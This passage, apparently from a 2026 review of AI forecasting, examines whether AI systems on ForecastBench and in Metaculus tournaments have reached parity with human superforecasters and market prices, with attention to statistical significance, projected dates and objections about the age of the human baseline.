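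The test used FRI's adjusted scores, which compare forecasters with the market price on the due date. That price is more accurate than the older one the systems were given, so a system that copied the older price perfectly could be among the 442. So Dominus isn't quite right that the 442 scored worse than the price they were given. The stricter standard is reasonable for outside systems with web access, which can look up the newer price.

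Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market by a statistically significant margin. Before correction, Cassi was 0.0220 better than the market (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters were 0.0173 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled it out for its high rank on market questions, which largely reflects the same results that Dominus tested.

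### Other evidence on beating the price

Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems itself, tested how much forecasts add to the information in the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probability and measured the improvement. Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding leading models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%.

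The human figure comes from only 23 superforecasters in a single round, so its exact size is uncertain. The model figure is for the standard models that FRI runs itself. Outside systems with search and other tools added somewhat more, although Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile.

Murphy tested some of those more elaborate systems on 200 market questions from autumn 2025. The price alone had an index of 81.5%, Cassi's system had 82.0%, and Murphy's own system had 83.8%. His system's lead over the price was not statistically significant, but 200 questions are too few to rule out a real advantage of that size. Another limitation is that his system answered after the events had happened, relying on filters to keep later information out of its searches.

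Results from other question sets are mixed on whether combining AI forecasts with the market price improves on the price alone. In *ForecastGym* (2026), another live benchmark, the market had a Brier score of 0.176 and the best model 0.217. Averaging the models' forecasts with the price didn't beat the market either, even when the price had 80% of the weight. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on questions from heavily traded markets, its AI system was less accurate than the market, while a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. On ForecastBench, a forecaster can therefore have information that the market price doesn't reflect and still rank below one that copies the price.

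## How AI systems closed the gap, and whether they have reached parity

When FRI relaunched the leaderboard in October 2025, superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 Brier points. That gap was two-thirds the size of the improvement from GPT-4 (0.131) to GPT-4.5 (0.101), which had taken nearly two years. The public median had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, but Bastani and colleagues now ranked it 22nd. Nine months later, FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters.

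| Date | Measure | Superforecaster median | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Overall Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| March 2026 | Overall Brier Index (higher is better) | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6% | 76.6% |

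Since the superforecasters' scores shift as more questions resolve, the gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

The gap narrowed slowly at first. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the first outside entries, from Elon Musk's company xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI, had tied for second place. They were 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, a gap FRI estimated to equal about a year of progress. In April, Good Judgment wrote that superforecasters still led on dataset questions, market questions and overall.

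AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 29 June, a new entry from Cassi passed them on market questions. Dominus lists the entry as "Cassi-2026-05-10", which suggests it made its first forecasts on 10 May. If so, it took the lead on the first day it could appear on the leaderboard, 50 days after those forecasts.

The index figures for April imply that the best AI system was then about 0.0025 Brier points worse than the market price on market questions. By August, Cassi's new entry was 0.0220 points better than the price. At the 0.015 points a year that FRI had estimated for market questions, this improvement would have taken more than a year and a half. Some of it may be luck, as the 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the price runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403.

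The superforecasters were still first overall in July. Lightning Rod, which also competes on the benchmark, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that the superforecasters' overall index was 69.3% early that month, with the top AI systems inside their confidence interval. FRI announced on 16 July that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also said that 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast, so the 17 entries were not independent successes.

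### How Cassi's system works

Cassi described its method to FRI in January. For each question, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent information from the web, and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models (o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then make forecasts. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

For market questions, Cassi's system has an extra step called crowd adjustment. The system compares its forecast with the market price, and if the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. Bastani and colleagues report that the system scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better with this step than without it. If that is the difference in overall score, the gain on market questions was nearly 0.02, because they make up half of the total. Cassi's entry therefore used the crowd's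 opinion as well as its own research, as the superforecasters had done in 2024.

xAI did almost as little as possible. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and the model's standard tools for searching the web, searching posts on X and running code. It then averaged eight forecasts. This tied with Cassi's more elaborate system in January.

By July, Cassi had improved how its system gathers and combines information but kept a similar overall design. FRI did not report which language models the new version used, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Cassi's own changes.

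*AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its own research, has better evidence on the value of the extra software. It reports that the five best bots with such software in an autumn 2025 tournament beat a plain version of the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the software's advantage equalled roughly 6 to 12 months of model improvement. The models in FRI's October 2025 ranking had no access to news and used simple prompts. Some of the later narrowing of the gap therefore probably came from opening the leaderboard to teams that gave their models better tools.

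### The projected dates

FRI had been projecting the date of parity by fitting a straight line to the best models' scores over time and finding where the line reached the superforecasters' score.

| Projection published | Questions | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Market | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
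| October 2025 | All | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | All | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026, by Brier score | All | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026, by Brier Index | All | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

The October projection for all questions is later than the separate projections for dataset questions and market questions, probably because a different model led on each type. OpenAI's o3 was the best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, but matching the superforecasters overall requires one system that is good at both.

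The dataset projection was only a month late. January's update moved the market projection from March to August 2026, and Cassi passed the superforecasters between those dates. The overall projection is harder to judge because it was for the date when the best AI system's expected score would equal the superforecasters'. When FRI announced likely parity in July, it reported only that the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. That announcement came four months before the date FRI had projected in October and January, and ten months before the date in its latest projection.

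Kučinskas and colleagues warned that the trend lines used only a few models over about two years, and that the intervals assumed progress would stay linear. The last two-month delay came only from the change of scale, because a straight trend in Brier scores is curved in the Brier Index.

FRI also asked superforecasters when AI would beat the benchmark, as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. It published the results in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to describing the answers as "bullish" about AI and argues that FRI's blog post left out much of the nuance in the full report.

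### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

FRI tested the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system. This means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of the superforecasters leading by at least as much as they did.

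None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy at the usual 0.05 standard. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality when the measurement is imprecise. On ten questions, almost any sensible forecaster would be indistinguishable from a superforecaster. ForecastBench has far more, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, and 521 resolved dataset forecasts make up the other half.

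If the errors are normally distributed, a one-sided p-value of 0.14 means the observed gap is about 1.1 times its standard error. A 95% interval would then run from a modest lead for Google DeepMind's system to a superforecaster lead nearly three times the observed one. To show that the two are practically equal, FRI would need to choose in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. It did not report such a test.

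Cassi's position on the leaderboard probably overstates its accuracy somewhat, although it has also done well in other tournaments. The leaderboard had 273 entries in August, and the top entry in a list that long has usually been lucky as well as good. This selection effect does not apply to the superforecaster median, which was not chosen from hundreds of entries after the results were known.

FRI was fairly cautious in its announcement. It said that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than AI outperformance, and that rankings could change as more questions resolve. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further in November, citing the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans. In July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he had called the best humans and bots too close to tell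 apart clearly, and guessed that humans were still slightly better outside finance. His July assessment is closer to what the ForecastBench data support.

### The dispute over the 2024 forecasts

Good Judgment replied to FRI on 24 July. It objected mainly that FRI had compared continuously improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline" from a single 2024 survey of superforecasters. It added that the participants had hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how its forecasters normally work.

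The superforecasters answered questions about events after July 2024 using what people knew that month. FRI does not score those forecasts on the newer questions that current AI systems answer, so the superforecasters are not at a disadvantage for lacking recent news. The survey's age still matters because FRI has to link the superforecasters to current AI systems through a growing chain of older models.

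Superforecasters may also be harder to match in 2026 than they were in 2024, although part of their improvement would come from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI for research.

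The lack of updating applies to AI systems too, so it does not obviously favour them, although superforecasters might gain more from updating.

The second half of the survey was a group stage, so the claim that the superforecasters worked largely alone is only half right. FRI also used the median of their forecasts, which gave them some of the benefit of a crowd. The randomised trials that Good Judgment cites don't show how much better these superforecasters would have done with more time together.

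A stronger version of the objection would be that AI developers get more practice. They can enter a new system every two weeks, study its results and try again, whereas the superforecasters had one attempt, two years ago, with no feedback from earlier rounds.

Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test comparing forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' advantage was small, since forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens.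 The test also covers few events, because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

Asking superforecasters again would settle much of this. FRI announced a new round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by 6 December. If the superforecasters and the leading AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, FRI can compare them directly, without the chain of older models. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 format to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer a continuing competition with updates, several question formats and topics chosen by decision-makers. Such a competition would test a broader skill, but a simple repeat would still answer the objection that the human forecasts are old.

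### Tests on questions that had already resolved

Some researchers have compared AI systems with the 2024 superforecasters more directly, by running new systems on old ForecastBench questions. AIA Forecaster, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, scored 0.108 on two rounds that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. This avoids the difficulty adjustment, but a system that searches the web while answering an old question may find the answer or a later article that reveals it.

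AIA Forecaster's developers measured this kind of leakage in 1.65% of search results. The system's lead was only 0.003, so leaks that reduced the error to zero on just 3% of questions of average difficulty would account for all of it. The share of questions affected could be higher than 1.65%, because one question can produce many search results. The developers ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, but it compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters, and was too small to show which was more accurate.

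Murphy's BLF system has the same weakness, because its search filters can miss a page updated after the event. The underlying language model may also have learned the answer in training.

An earlier claim of this kind did not hold up well. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system was ahead only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Danny Halawi, one of ForecastBench's authors, found that the result did not replicate on other questions. Later systems have better safeguards, but tests on old questions still can't establish a lead of a few thousandths of a point.

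### Current professionals against current bots

Metaculus provides the best outside check, because it gives its professional forecasters and bots the same new questions during the same season and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combines each team's forecasts and scores the bots against the professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

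| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The measured gap is smaller in summer than in spring, but the interval is wider, so the summer result is not stronger evidence of equality. Metaculus similarly warned that the lack of a significant difference in its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

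Still, the change since mid-2025 is much too large to be noise, and it fits the timing of the ForecastBench results. Good Judgment's July remark that Metaculus's professionals had led every quarterly competition by a large margin was a fair description of most earlier seasons, but not of 2026.

The spring results suggest that the remaining human advantage may depend on the type of question. The bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions but +3.47 on the 21 questions that asked for a number. Both samples are small, and ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions. Professionals did better on 64% of all questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

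Cassi's bot also competed in the spring tournament. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, all ten professionals finished above it. That tournament ended in April, before Cassi's leading ForecastBench entry made its first forecasts, so the two results may come from different versions of the system.

The bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup on 20 August. A year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The Cup has only about 50 questions a season, and luck strongly affects the ranking. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top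 ten partway through the summer.
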